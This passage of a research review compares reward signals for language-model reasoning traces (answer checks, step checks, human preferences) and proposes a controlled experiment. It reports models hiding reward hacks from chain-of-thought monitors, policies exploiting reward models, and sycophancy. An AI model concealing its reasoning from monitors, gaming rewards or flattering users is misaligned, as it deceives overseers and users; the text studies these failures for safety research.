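According to OpenAI, a trace can be revealing because training doesn't penalise its contents. Training gives the policy no reward for making the trace look good, and favours whatever reasoning helps it earn the final reward. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to traces did better than those that saw only actions, and that longer traces were usually easier to monitor.

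Rewarding a model's reasoning trace directly can make the trace a less reliable record of what the model did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026), states that the share of reward hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during a small run with such a reward. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the trace, which suggests that rewarding the trace caused the change.

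The effect may depend on how strong the pressure is. OpenAI accidentally graded reasoning traces while training several released models and found no clear loss of monitorability, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Excluding the trace from the reward is only a partial solution. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that rewarding outputs alone can also make traces less informative, and presents two mitigations that improved the combination of monitorability and task performance. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward, which covered only the final summary, may therefore still have influenced the trace.

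Google's result and the faithfulness gains both come from rewarding traces, so rewarding a trace doesn't always make it less candid. The effect depends on whether the policy can get a higher reward by leaving something out. An omission can raise the reward if the scorer judges only how the text reads, because it can't mark down a step that isn't there. The same applies to step-validity and coherence scores. But under a reward for informativeness, omitting something that would help predict the output lowers the score.

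The evidence for harm is more concrete than the evidence for improvement. Google counted reward hacks, and the share that went unmentioned more than tripled. FaithMATE's average gain with direct preference optimisation was 0.020, on tests that sometimes conflict and that don't measure reward hacking. Bakker and Anwar's results are more encouraging, because they include a recovery in a model that had been trained against a monitor, which suggests that some of the damage is reversible.

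Traces may also become less revealing for reasons unrelated to rewards. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied two indirect signs of this: how well models solve problems without a trace, and how well they can control what they write in one. Models that were better at predicting text before fine-tuning could do more without a trace, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase control. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the pseudonymous writer draganover (2026) gathers more evidence that better text prediction is linked to doing more without a trace. As models solve harder problems without a trace, more tasks will resemble Anthropic's quiz questions, where the trace was optional.

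## What direct comparisons have found

Most direct comparisons are between rewarding correct final answers and rewarding correct steps. Both rewards judge correctness, so these experiments fall in the lower row of the table of judges and units and should differ only in the unit judged. In practice, the step-trained model often gets extra information too. Fewer experiments use a human preference reward, and those closest to comparing it with step rewards don't include a step-trained policy.

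### Right answers with faulty steps

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of this kind. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, split into 7,118 for training and 1,319 for testing. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with a right answer contained at least one wrong step, which they called trace error. To measure trace error, annotators checked 200 solutions with right answers from each of ten models.

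In each round of training, the model wrote many solutions to every problem and then learned to imitate a selection of them. The team tried three ways of selecting:

- keep solutions with the right final answer
- keep the solution that scores highest under a reward model trained on final answers
- build a solution line by line, each time keeping the best of 96 candidates according to a reward model trained on human step labels

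Some runs started from a model given only five worked examples in its prompt. Others started from a model fine-tuned to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions, which the team also counts as process supervision. At test time, a majority vote or a reward model chose among 96 solutions.

| Starting point | Further training | Final choice | Wrong answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
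| Human solutions | None | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Five examples | Right answers | Answer-trained model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | None | Answer-trained model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | None | Step-trained model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Five examples | Answer-trained model | Answer-trained model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions | Answer-trained model | Answer-trained model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
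| Human solutions | Step-trained model | Step-trained model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows differ by about one point in final answers but by more than eight in trace error. One solution from the run that rewarded only right answers contained the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct total of 12 face masks.

The best-known result, a fall in trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%, compares an earlier, prompted model with 540 billion parameters to a model trained against a reward model that learned from final answers. It therefore doesn't measure the benefit of step labels. Training against a reward model that learned from step labels gave 3.8%. Depending on whether one or both annotators had to see a fault, the 3.4% figure ranges from 0.0% to 6.8% and the 3.8% figure from 0.5% to 7.1%, so the experiment doesn't show which reward model leads to lower trace error.

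The answer-trained reward model did so well because it learned to imitate step feedback. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for the model to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. They warn that this result may not hold outside mathematics, because in other domains a bad step can help earn a good rating. For example, manipulating a user can raise the user's reported satisfaction.

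The two reward models were also trained on different amounts of data. The answer-trained model learned from 96 solutions per problem. The step-trained model started from the answer-trained model's parameters and was trained further on human labels for 1,560 solutions. The near-tie therefore shows how much a small set of human labels added to a model that already judged steps fairly well.

### A step reward with reference solutions

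The gap was larger for a much smaller model on the same problems. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO under five rewards, keeping the other settings fixed. The answer reward was 1 or 0. The step reward was the share of steps that matched an intermediate result in GSM8K's reference solution, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The other three rewards were mixtures of these two.

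They measured accuracy on the full test set and examined the traces on 45 questions (15 easy, 15 medium and 15 hard). In the table, length deviation is the difference in number of steps between a trace and the reference solution.

| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces | Length deviation | Matching steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.13% | 0.56 | 3.00 | 0.79 |
| Answers only | 53.75% | 0.40 | 3.64 | 0.77 |
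| 10% steps, 90% answers | 49.30% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Half and half | 57.40% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| 90% steps, 10% answers | 61.10% | 0.60 | 3.49 | 0.84 |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 0.22 | 6.49 | 0.64 |

In the paper's table, about 10 of the 45 traces from step-only training were valid, compared with 18 from answer-only training, and the step-only traces were further from the reference length. The abstract reports the opposite, that step-only training gave more valid steps and lengths closer to the reference. That description does fit the mixture with 90% steps.

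A sample of 45 is too small to establish that step rewards harm reasoning. In this sample, the step-only policy unexpectedly had a lower share of matching steps than the untrained model, although its training rewarded a higher share. This may be partly because long problems are much more common in the sample than in the test set.

The ten-point accuracy gain is better supported, but its cause is unclear. The step reward compared each line with a worked solution, while the answer reward used only the final number, so the step-trained policy learned from more information about every problem. The step reward also gave partial credit. With only five attempts per problem, a yes-or-no reward will often give them all the same score, which leaves GRPO no differences to learn from.

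Palandye and colleagues averaged the step scores into one number per response, and GRPO then gave every token in that response the same advantage. Their experiment therefore compares two ways of checking a response, and better credit for individual steps can't explain the result.

### Chess, where a program can check the claims

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) added step checks to the answer reward for the task of finding the best move in a chess position. They first fine-tuned two eight-billion-parameter models on 10,000 synthetic traces, each comparing three candidate moves in a fixed format. The fixed format let a program pick out claims such as "this captures a pawn" or "Black's win rate is 87%" and check them against the rules or against Stockfish, a strong chess engine.

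The reward was the sum of a format score, a move score and a weighted average of the claim scores. The weights shifted during training towards the kinds of claim the model still got wrong. A comparison run left out only the claim scores. Both runs used GRPO on positions from the same 50,000 puzzles.

| Model and training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Move agrees with own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
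| Qwen, imitation only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Qwen, move reward | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen, move and claim rewards | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| Llama, imitation only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| Llama, move reward | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
| Llama, move and claim rewards | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

The step checks barely changed how often the models found the best move, but they changed the analysis substantially. After training on moves alone, the Llama model contradicted its own win-rate estimates in nearly 70% of positions. The Qwen model came to analyse an average of 1.65 distinct candidate moves instead of 2.20, often repeating one move when it should have compared several.

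Some of this improvement is expected, because the training rewarded accurate win rates and the test measured them. For a more independent check, Kim and colleagues had three language models rate the explanations from 1 to 5. At matched accuracy, the Qwen model with claim rewards averaged 3.42, and one trained on moves alone averaged 2.58. But the second model had not been fine-tuned on formatted traces, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the format from that of the reward.

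The team repeated the main experiment on GSM8K with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was almost the same with answer-only training (76.0%) as with the combined reward (76.3%), which also checks steps. Compared with answer-only training, the combined reward raised the share of correct calculations from 65.8% to 90.5%, and the share of final answers that matched the trace's conclusion from 62.1% to 88.9%.

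The steps-only policy of Palandye and colleagues gained ten points of accuracy on the same problems, while this one gained almost nothing. One difference is that the arithmetic checks test only whether a calculation is right, so they give no information about how to solve the problem. The earlier gain may therefore have come from extra information. The chess result is a reason for caution, because the claim checks there added information from a strong engine and accuracy still hardly changed. However, the chess move reward was already graded, using a network's estimate of the chance of winning after each move.

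### Does the advantage survive outside mathematics?

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared four types of scorer by having each choose one of several finished solutions. They did not train a policy. Two of the scorers were classifiers, and the other two wrote a critique before their verdict. In each pair, one was trained on final-answer labels and the other on step labels. All four started from the same models.

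In mathematics, the step-trained classifier beat the answer-trained one, as in the experiment by Lightman and colleagues. But the two classifiers did about equally well on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 subjects, including law and health. Among the critique writers, the one trained on answers was the best scorer overall, while the one trained on steps did worse than the other three. The pattern held when the scorers started from other models.

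Long traces are part of the explanation. If a scorer rejects a solution for its worst step, each added step is another chance to reject a correct solution by mistake. A scorer that wrongly rejects 2% of good steps, with independent errors, rejects 18% of flawless ten-step solutions and 64% of flawless fifty-step ones. Lee and colleagues prove a related result: under certain assumptions, a step scorer's error grows at least in proportion to length, while an answer scorer's error stays bounded. In their data, the critique writer trained on steps tended to help less in subjects with longer traces (a correlation of −0.61), while the one trained on answers tended to help more (0.40).

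People labelled the mathematics steps, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled the steps for the other subjects, which came from MMLU-Pro. When the team flipped some of the human labels at random, the step-trained classifier performed much worse. The results in other subjects may therefore reflect the use of model-generated labels more than the effect of scoring steps. Using new labels from a stronger model, while also filtering the training data less strictly, did not fix the critique writer's poor results.

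Filtering also hurt the step-trained scorer. The team kept a critique for training only if its verdicts matched the labels, and a critique of a long trace has to match many step labels. The step-trained scorer therefore had 94,156 training examples, compared with 171,780 for the answer-trained one, and the missing examples were mostly long traces.

As in the earlier tests of choosing among solutions, counting only final answers favours scorers that predict whether the answer is correct. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of solutions contain a wrong step but reach the correct answer, and a test that counts only final answers would treat a step scorer's rejection of one as a mistake. This is reasonable if a developer only wants the right answer, but not if people will rely on the explanation.

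Scorers trained on final answers also use the intermediate steps. Replacing those steps with steps from other solutions made the scorers much less accurate. This result, from newer models, supports the earlier finding by Uesato and colleagues.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) also found that models grade their own responses in mathematics and coding better by judging each step than by judging the outcome. But this ability could decline as the models trained on automatically checked rewards, which is a problem for any method that relies on a model to supervise itself.

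### The same preference reward, with and without a trace

Theoretical work often groups human preferences with checks of the final answer. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), for example, treats preferences between whole responses as an extension of outcome supervision, since neither shows which step was responsible for the result. This grouping is useful for comparing feedback on steps with feedback on whole responses, but it leaves open what changes when people's approval replaces a check of correctness.

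The comparison by Yin and colleagues described earlier addresses that question by changing only the judge. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) instead kept the preference reward and varied whether the model wrote a trace before responding. The reward model, trained on human preferences, scored only the response. They trained both policies in each pair on the same 7,500 prompts, taken mostly from real conversations.

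In most runs, the policies first learned to imitate about 6,000 examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The examples included a trace for only one policy in each pair. Two pairs skipped this warm start. For the runs that used GRPO, the table gives the average score on three chat benchmarks, one of which allows negative scores.

| Starting model | Before: no trace | Before: trace | After: no trace | After: trace |
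|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no warm start | −28.4 | −28.7 | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no warm start | −19.8 | −20.8 | 23.5 | 29.0 |

Every policy with a trace finished ahead of its counterpart without one. The last two rows are the clearest evidence, because the policies in each pair started almost level and the one with a trace finished more than five points ahead. In the first two rows, the warm start created the lead and reinforcement learning narrowed it.

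A preference reward can teach a model to use a reasoning trace without scoring it. Before reinforcement learning, the traces tended to contain section-by-section plans for the response. Afterwards, they more often began with a list of the request's constraints and included revisions to earlier parts of the plan.

These results don't show that the reasoning became more accurate. Traces made little difference on MATH-500, and the warm-started Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.3 with a trace and 72.8 without one on a test of general knowledge. Both kinds of policy also exploited the reward model. Those without traces relied on surface features such as bullet lists, while those with traces used subtler tricks such as baiting the user into continuing the conversation.

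The choice of reward model mattered more than whether the policy used a trace. With the warm-started Llama-3.1-8B, policies with traces averaged 39.0 under the strongest reward model that Bhaskar and colleagues tried and 14.8 under the weakest. A comparison between preference rewards and step scores could therefore favor either one, depending on which preference model the researchers pick.

### Step rewards against sycophancy

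Sycophancy is a natural test for step rewards, since preference rewards can make it worse. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, proposed a method called SMART that rewards each step for reducing uncertainty about the answer. If $H_t$ is the entropy of the answer distribution after step $t$, a measure of how undecided the model is, then before any rescaling the progress rewards are

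$$r_t=H_{t-1}-H_t,\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t=H_0-H_T$$

The sum depends only on how undecided the model is at the start and at the end. On a true-or-false question, moving from 50% confidence in each answer to 90% confidence in either one earns 0.37. Training therefore needs a separate outcome reward to favor the right answer.

SMART collects traces with a tree search that tries more continuations where the model is uncertain, then trains the policy on the stored traces. With three models of about seven billion parameters, Beigi and colleagues report improvements in truthfulness of 31.9% to 46.4% across two kinds of sycophancy: abandoning a correct answer when a user challenges it, and adopting an error from the user's question.

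A later comparison was much less favourable. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) tested SMART and four other methods on SmolLM3-3B. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions and used 800 for training and 100 for testing. They asked each test question with and without a user's opinion and counted how often the answer changed. Before training, the answer changed on 23% or 24% of questions.

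| Method | Answers that change after training | Change in accuracy with the opinion present |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating correct answers | 1.0% | +22 points |
| Adjusting selected parts of the model | 3.0% | +19 points |
| Bayesian truth serum | 4.0% | +13 points |
| Answer checks with GRPO | 5.1% | +17 points |
| SMART | 17.2% | 0 points |

Mytsyk and colleagues propose using the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule that Prelec published in 2004, as the reward in GRPO. This reward requires neither correct answers nor human preferences. The model answers each question 64 times and also predicts how often people would choose each answer. An answer gets a higher reward if it is more common among the 64 than those predictions implied. If 48 of the 64 responses are "false" and the typical prediction for "false" was 60%, each of those 48 gets $\ln(0.75/0.60)\approx 0.22$, plus a score for the accuracy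 of its own prediction.

Plain answer checks reduced sycophancy far more than SMART did, so dense step rewards were not necessary here. But this doesn't show that they are harmful, because SMART also used a different algorithm. It replayed stored traces, while the answer-checking run kept sampling new ones and used about six times as much training compute, not counting SMART's initial search. Mytsyk and colleagues also made several changes to the published method, including training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They ran each method only once, and SMART's own improvement could have been due to chance.

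The comparison included no policy trained on human preferences, so it can't show whether step rewards would avoid the sycophancy that a preference reward encourages. It also measured only the answers, not whether the reasoning behind them was sound.

### How much room step scoring has

Scoring a model's reasoning steps can add most where checking only the final answer lets through a lot of bad reasoning. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models very rarely reached a right answer through invalid reasoning on MATH500. They also had models write a critique of two responses and pick the one that people preferred. The critique was flawed in 26.10% of correct picks by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% of those by a seven-billion-parameter judge.

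The number of possible answers explains much of the difference. Suppose a judge can evaluate 60% of the pairs correctly and guesses on the rest. It picks the right answer 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct picks are guesses. If each question had 100 equally likely answers instead of two, fewer than 1% of the correct answers would be guesses. The true-or-false questions in the sycophancy experiment also have only two possible answers, so guessing inflates their scores in the same way.

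The measurements for judging are less certain than those for mathematics. Wang and colleagues counted a critique as sound if its main points resembled those in a human critique, so a good objection that the person had not raised would count as flawed. When the strongest model did the matching, this measure was right on 92% of 49 hand-labelled examples, compared with 73% when the same model judged directly whether a critique was sound.

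Right answers can come from flawed reasoning in mathematics too, and about half of those in the hardest part of ProcessBench contain a wrong step. On grade-school problems, the room for improvement seems to have shrunk as models improved. Trace errors were 11–20% in the 2022 runs without a reward model and 3.5% in ProcessBench. A finding that step scores add little on easy mathematics is therefore weak evidence about harder problems or about judging.

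Wang and colleagues also tested whether rewarding judges for critiques that resemble human ones makes them more accurate. They used GRPO to train two judges, with seven and eight billion parameters, on the same preference data with and without a bonus for such critiques. The bonus applied only when the judge picked the right response. After about 70 training steps, both judges with the bonus were consistently more accurate than those trained on picks alone. As in the similar experiment on judges' reasons described earlier, the judges with the bonus received more information, from the human critiques, as well as a different kind of score.

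To reduce the need for human critiques, the team trained another model to predict the bonus and kept updating it as the judge changed. This worked about as well as having a human critique for every example. However, the bonus scores each critique as a whole, so the reasons behind a preference are scored together rather than one at a time.

### What each experiment kept the same

None of these experiments compares a policy trained on step-correctness labels with one trained on human preferences while keeping the model, prompts and algorithm the same. The closest comparisons change either the judge or the unit being judged, and several also change how much information the reward contains.

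| Study | Cells compared | Held fixed | Let vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Correctness of whole responses and of steps | Base model and problems | Labels, amount of data, selection by response or by line, and sometimes the starting point |
| Palandye and colleagues | Correctness of whole responses and of steps, averaged per response | Model, problems, algorithm and settings | What the reward checks, use of reference solutions, and graded or yes-or-no scores |
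| Kim and colleagues | Correctness of whole responses, with and without steps | In the main runs, the model, warm start, data, algorithm and answer reward | Claim checks and the information they bring |
| Lee and colleagues | Correctness of whole responses and of steps | Starting models and candidate solutions | Training labels and how scores combine; across subjects, also who labelled the steps |
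| Yin and colleagues | Preference and correctness, both for whole responses | Model, prompts and optimiser | The judge |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Preference for whole responses only | Reward model, prompts and algorithm within each pair | Whether the policy writes a trace, and the warm-start examples |
| Mytsyk and colleagues | Correctness of whole responses, with and without step progress, beside other methods | Base model, questions and test | Reward, algorithm, search and compute |
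| Wang and colleagues | A judge's agreement with human preferences, with and without human critiques | Starting models, preference data and algorithm | The critique bonus and the information in it |

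## Experiments that would tell the signals apart

A laboratory could use existing methods to run the missing comparison between step-correctness labels and human preferences. It would make sense to check first, without any training, whether the two signals rank the same traces in the same order. If they do, there is little reason to compare them in training runs.

### Scoring the same traces

The laboratory samples 16 responses to each of 500 prompts from one base model. Half of the prompts are reasoning problems, and half are factual questions from users who state a belief that is sometimes false. A preference model, an answer checker, a step-validity scorer and a progress scorer then score all 8,000 responses. Their scales differ, so the useful comparison is between rankings. For two signals $r_1$ and $r_2$, the disagreement rate is the share of pairs of responses to the same prompt that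 they put in opposite orders:

$$D=P\Big[\big(r_1(y)-r_1(y')\big)\big(r_2(y)-r_2(y')\big)<0\Big]$$

Some of the disagreement between a preference model and a step scorer is noise. Two preference models trained on the same labels with different random seeds will rank some pairs of responses differently, and so will two step scorers. If two models of the same kind disagree on about 10% of pairs, but the preference model and the step scorer disagree on 30%, noise explains only part of that 30%.

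Experiments should separately count ties, where a signal gives two responses the same score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards as compressed versions of what people want, so quite different behaviours can get the same score. Its example is a flawed reward that scores a valid proof and a fabricated argument equally. An answer checker creates such a tie whenever two responses both reach the right answer. Pairs that one signal ties and another separates show which differences a model cannot learn from the first signal.

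Annotators who have reference solutions then check a random sample of the disagreements without seeing the scores. The most informative cases are right answers with a wrong step, wrong answers that follow a single late mistake, pleasing but false replies, and accurate replies that people dislike. Lightman and colleagues did something similar when they sent labelers wrong solutions that their scorer had rated highly.

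Natural responses differ in many ways at once, so edited ones are a useful supplement. Take the user who thinks that the primes below 20 add up to 78. The laboratory writes four replies, which vary only in the total they give and in how warm they are, and a preference model might score them like this (the numbers are invented):

| Reply | Warm | Curt |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct total, 77 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
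| Accepts the user's total, 78 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Warmth is worth 0.8 here and correctness 0.4. The warm falsehood therefore scores 0.4 higher than the curt correction, which corresponds to a 60% win rate. A good step-validity scorer should give warmth a value close to zero.

A last check is whether the step score adds anything to the preference score. Using the annotators' verdicts on a random sample of all the responses, the laboratory fits

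$$\log\frac{P(\text{sound})}{1-P(\text{sound})}=a+b\,r_{\text{preference}}+c\,r_{\text{step}}$$

and tests the fit on prompts it held back. If the predictions are no better with the step score than without it, the step score told the laboratory nothing new about which responses were sound. It could still be useful for locating an error within a response.

### Forecasting the effect of training

The same scores can forecast which way training will push a trait. Shapira and colleagues prove this for any trait $g$ that can be measured on a bounded scale, such as agreeing with a false belief or having a wrong step behind a right answer. With $\beta$ as the weight of the KL penalty, the best policy changes the trait's average on a prompt by

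$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(g,r)$$

The approximation holds when optimisation is weak. In the earlier example, the starting policy agrees with the wrong total 30% of the time, and agreement scores 0.41 more than correction. The covariance is $0.3\times0.7\times0.41\approx0.086$, so at $\beta=1$ the approximation gives a rise of 8.6 points, close to the exact rise of 9.2. At $\beta=0.1$ it gives a rise of 86 points, which is impossible because it would take the agreement rate above 100%, so the laboratory has to use the exact formula.

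Shapira and colleagues tested such forecasts for sycophancy. The proposed extension to every trait and every signal would give the laboratory a list of predicted directions before any training. A forecast can fail because the scorer behaves differently on text that the base model rarely writes, or because training on some prompts changes behaviour on others.

### The crossed training experiment

The core of the training experiment has four arms. In each, the judge reads the trace and answers one of two questions (which do you prefer, or is it correct) about one of two units (the whole response or a step). Five more arms separate explanations that the core arms can't distinguish.

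| Arm | What the judge decides | What the judge reads | Where the score applies | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response preference (core) | Which response is preferable | Trace and answer | Whole response | Standard RLHF on complete outputs |
| Step preference (core) | Which next step is preferable | Trace so far | Each step | Gao and colleagues collected such labels for simulated characters |
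| Response check (core) | Whether all of it is correct | Trace and answer | Whole response | Lightman and colleagues, for training scorers |
| Step check (core) | Whether the step is correct | Trace so far | Each step | Uesato and colleagues, for selecting training solutions |
| Answer preference | Which answer is preferable | Answer | Whole response | DeepSeek's helpfulness reward, with a model as judge |
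| Answer check | Whether the answer is correct | Answer | Whole response | Standard for mathematics and code |
| Spread preference | As in response preference | Trace and answer | Each step | Nikulkov built a suitable scorer |
| Pooled step check | As in step check | Trace so far | Whole response, as an average | Palandye and colleagues, with reference solutions |
| Shuffled reward | Nothing | Nothing | Whole response | A proposed control |

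The shuffled arm takes the rewards from another arm and assigns them at random among the responses to each prompt, so the updates stay a similar size but carry no information about quality. It is useful because some of a trait's movement in any arm could come from training of any kind. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured how fine-tuning towards one trait changes others. On a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuning on neutral data shifted traits about half as much as fine-tuning towards a different trait typically did, and far less than fine-tuning towards the trait itself. Those models learned by imitation, so the figure may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

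### Keeping the arms comparable

Each arm gets the same number of annotator hours. In 1,000 hours, annotators who need 4 minutes per comparison produce 15,000 comparisons, while those who need 10 minutes to check every step of a solution check 6,000 solutions. Matching the number of labels would ignore the extra time that step labels take. The laboratory draws all annotators from one pool, assigns them to arms at random, and has them work on responses to the same prompts.

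Raters in every arm must also have the same access to an answer key. A rater who knows that the total is 77 will seldom prefer a reply that says 78, so showing the key would remove much of the sycophancy the experiment is meant to detect. Withholding it from all raters is fairer, provided they can solve the problems in the time they have. The answer-check arm then also uses human verdicts, and the experimenters keep the key for the final evaluation.

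To match compute, the laboratory counts everything each arm generates or scores, including extra candidate steps. Matching distance from the starting model takes more care, because equal KL weights don't produce equal distances. A weight of 0.1 allows a much larger move when scores range over ten points than when they lie between 0 and 1. The laboratory can save a copy of each policy as it reaches set distances, such as 1, 3 and 10 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). It can then compare copies at equal distance to judge what each reward teaches, and at equal compute to judge how fast the policy learns.

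Raters compare possible next steps that follow the same beginning, so scores for steps after different beginnings have no common zero, and adding them up over a trace gives an arbitrary total. One solution is to sample several candidate steps at each point and credit the chosen step with its score minus the candidates' average score. The step-check arm should use the same rule.

A fixed program should split the traces into steps, so that no policy gains by changing its line breaks. The judges should stay fixed too. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator that keep adapting to each other may come to share blind spots. Updating the judge in only some arms would also add another difference between the arms.

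### The same preference, spread over the trace

The spread-preference arm isolates the effect of when the reward is given. It uses the same preference model as the response-preference arm, trained by temporally coherent reward modelling to predict its own final score at every token. The response-preference arm receives only the final score $r_K$, while the spread-preference arm receives progress scores, which are the changes in the model's score over each step.

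Some ways of getting token-level scores also change the final judgement, so the choice of scorer matters. With an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, Nikulkov's method judged whole responses about as accurately as an ordinary preference model, at roughly 90%. An alternative that derives token scores from a loss like that of direct preference optimisation reached 83.0%. If the spread arm used that alternative, a difference between the arms could come from that arm's less accurate judgements.

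Nikulkov suggests pooling token scores into sentences or steps, since rewards for single tokens may be too noisy. The reinforcement learning runs still rewarded only the finished response, so training on the changes in score is only a proposal. The algorithm should credit each step with its own change plus all later ones, so that errors in the intermediate scores cancel, as the shaping theorem requires.

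By contrast, the pooled-step-check arm averages the step scores into one number, which keeps the information in the labels but removes their timing. If it does as well as the step-check arm, the benefit of step labels comes from what the judges noticed and has little to do with assigning credit to the right line.

### Hiding the trace from the judge

Comparing answer preference with response preference, and answer check with response check, shows what happens when the judge can read the trace. The step arms have no version that hides the trace, because nobody can score a step without reading it.

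A judge who reads the trace can reject a lucky guess, but may also reward the policy for making its trace look good. The planted-hint test can measure this harm. If showing judges the trace leads policies to conceal how they reached their answers, those policies should mention the hint less often when it sways them than policies whose judges see only the answer. The effect could be stronger when the reward is based on preference, because judges may dislike an admission such as "the note in the prompt gives the answer as C" even when it is true.

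### Rival predictions

The laboratory should write down what each explanation predicts before it measures anything, because afterwards almost any pattern can be made to fit.

If a trajectory signal only redistributes credit, it should change how quickly a policy learns but not its final behaviour. Spread preference is the clearest case because it adds no labels to those in response preference. The two arms should reach the same scores, and the spread arm should need fewer samples if its intermediate scores are good. A lasting difference would point to a fault in the implementation, such as normalisation that breaks the cancellation, or to runs that stopped too early.

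If the signal carries new information, the step-check policy should still make fewer hidden errors than the response-check policy after both have converged. A policy that learns slowly can look like one whose signal lacks that information, so the laboratory needs a stopping rule, such as less than one point of change over the last quarter of the run, and should extend any run that doesn't meet it.

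If the signal trains the model only to write text that looks like reasoning, the step score should rise, but accuracy should stay flat and the answer should not depend more on the steps than it did before. The traces might gain headings, restatements and remarks about checking the result.

These explanations can hold for different signals, and more than one can hold for the same signal. In the crossed design, if sycophancy comes from asking people what they prefer, asking about steps instead of whole responses should not remove it, and both preference arms should be more sycophantic than both correctness arms. If it comes from judging too much text at once, both step arms should be less sycophantic than both whole-response arms.

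### What to measure

The laboratory first measures accuracy on problems written after the base model's training data was collected. It sorts the problems by how often the base model solves them, and includes a subject that no arm trained on. If an arm has an advantage only on familiar problems, it could be repeating methods that its training rewarded.

Finding wrong steps behind right answers requires new annotators with reference solutions. The arms will get different problems right, which can distort the comparison. A policy that solves more hard problems may show more faulty steps because hard problems offer more chances for error. The fairest comparison therefore uses only the problems that every arm solves.

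For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues use the average agreement $A$ with a false belief, over prompts that convey one:

$$S(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{false}}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\big]\Big]$$

Asking the same questions neutrally shows which wrong answers the policy would have given anyway. The laboratory should also include users whose opinions are right, because a policy that contradicts everyone would score perfectly if the test included only users with false beliefs.

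Shuffling or altering the steps in a model's reasoning tests whether its answer depends on them. Reasoning models often repair such damage when they can keep writing, so the laboratory should run each test twice, once requiring an immediate answer and once allowing further reasoning. If the answer changes only when the model must answer immediately, this suggests that the model uses the steps and can recover from errors in them. If the answer doesn't change in either version, the model may not need the steps.

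*CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) measures more directly where a search agent's gain from training comes from. The trained agent and its untrained starting model produce a single run together, dividing four roles between them: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and extracting the final answer. Testing all 16 divisions shows how much each role contributes to the gain. Query writing never accounted for more than 15% of it. In larger models, and in those that already gave well-formatted answers, more of the gain came from answer extraction and less from reasoning.

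For the reward comparison, two roles are enough, writing the trace and writing the answer. Suppose accuracy is as follows (again with invented numbers):

| Who writes the trace | Untrained model writes the answer | Trained policy writes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 40% | 46% |
| Trained policy | 52% | 60% |

The trained traces add 12 points when the untrained model answers and 14 when the trained policy does. Averaging these attributes 13 of the 20 points gained to the traces and 7 to the answers, a division known as the Shapley value. A policy that had learned only to make its traces look like reasoning would show almost no gain from them. The test needs no retraining, so the laboratory could apply it to every arm.

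Testing each arm's model on tasks without a checkable answer shows whether better reasoning steps in mathematics lead to better advice or explanations. New raters compare the responses without knowing which arm produced them, and subject experts separately check them for errors. The raters' and experts' judgments should not be combined, because a single rating would again mix approval with quality.

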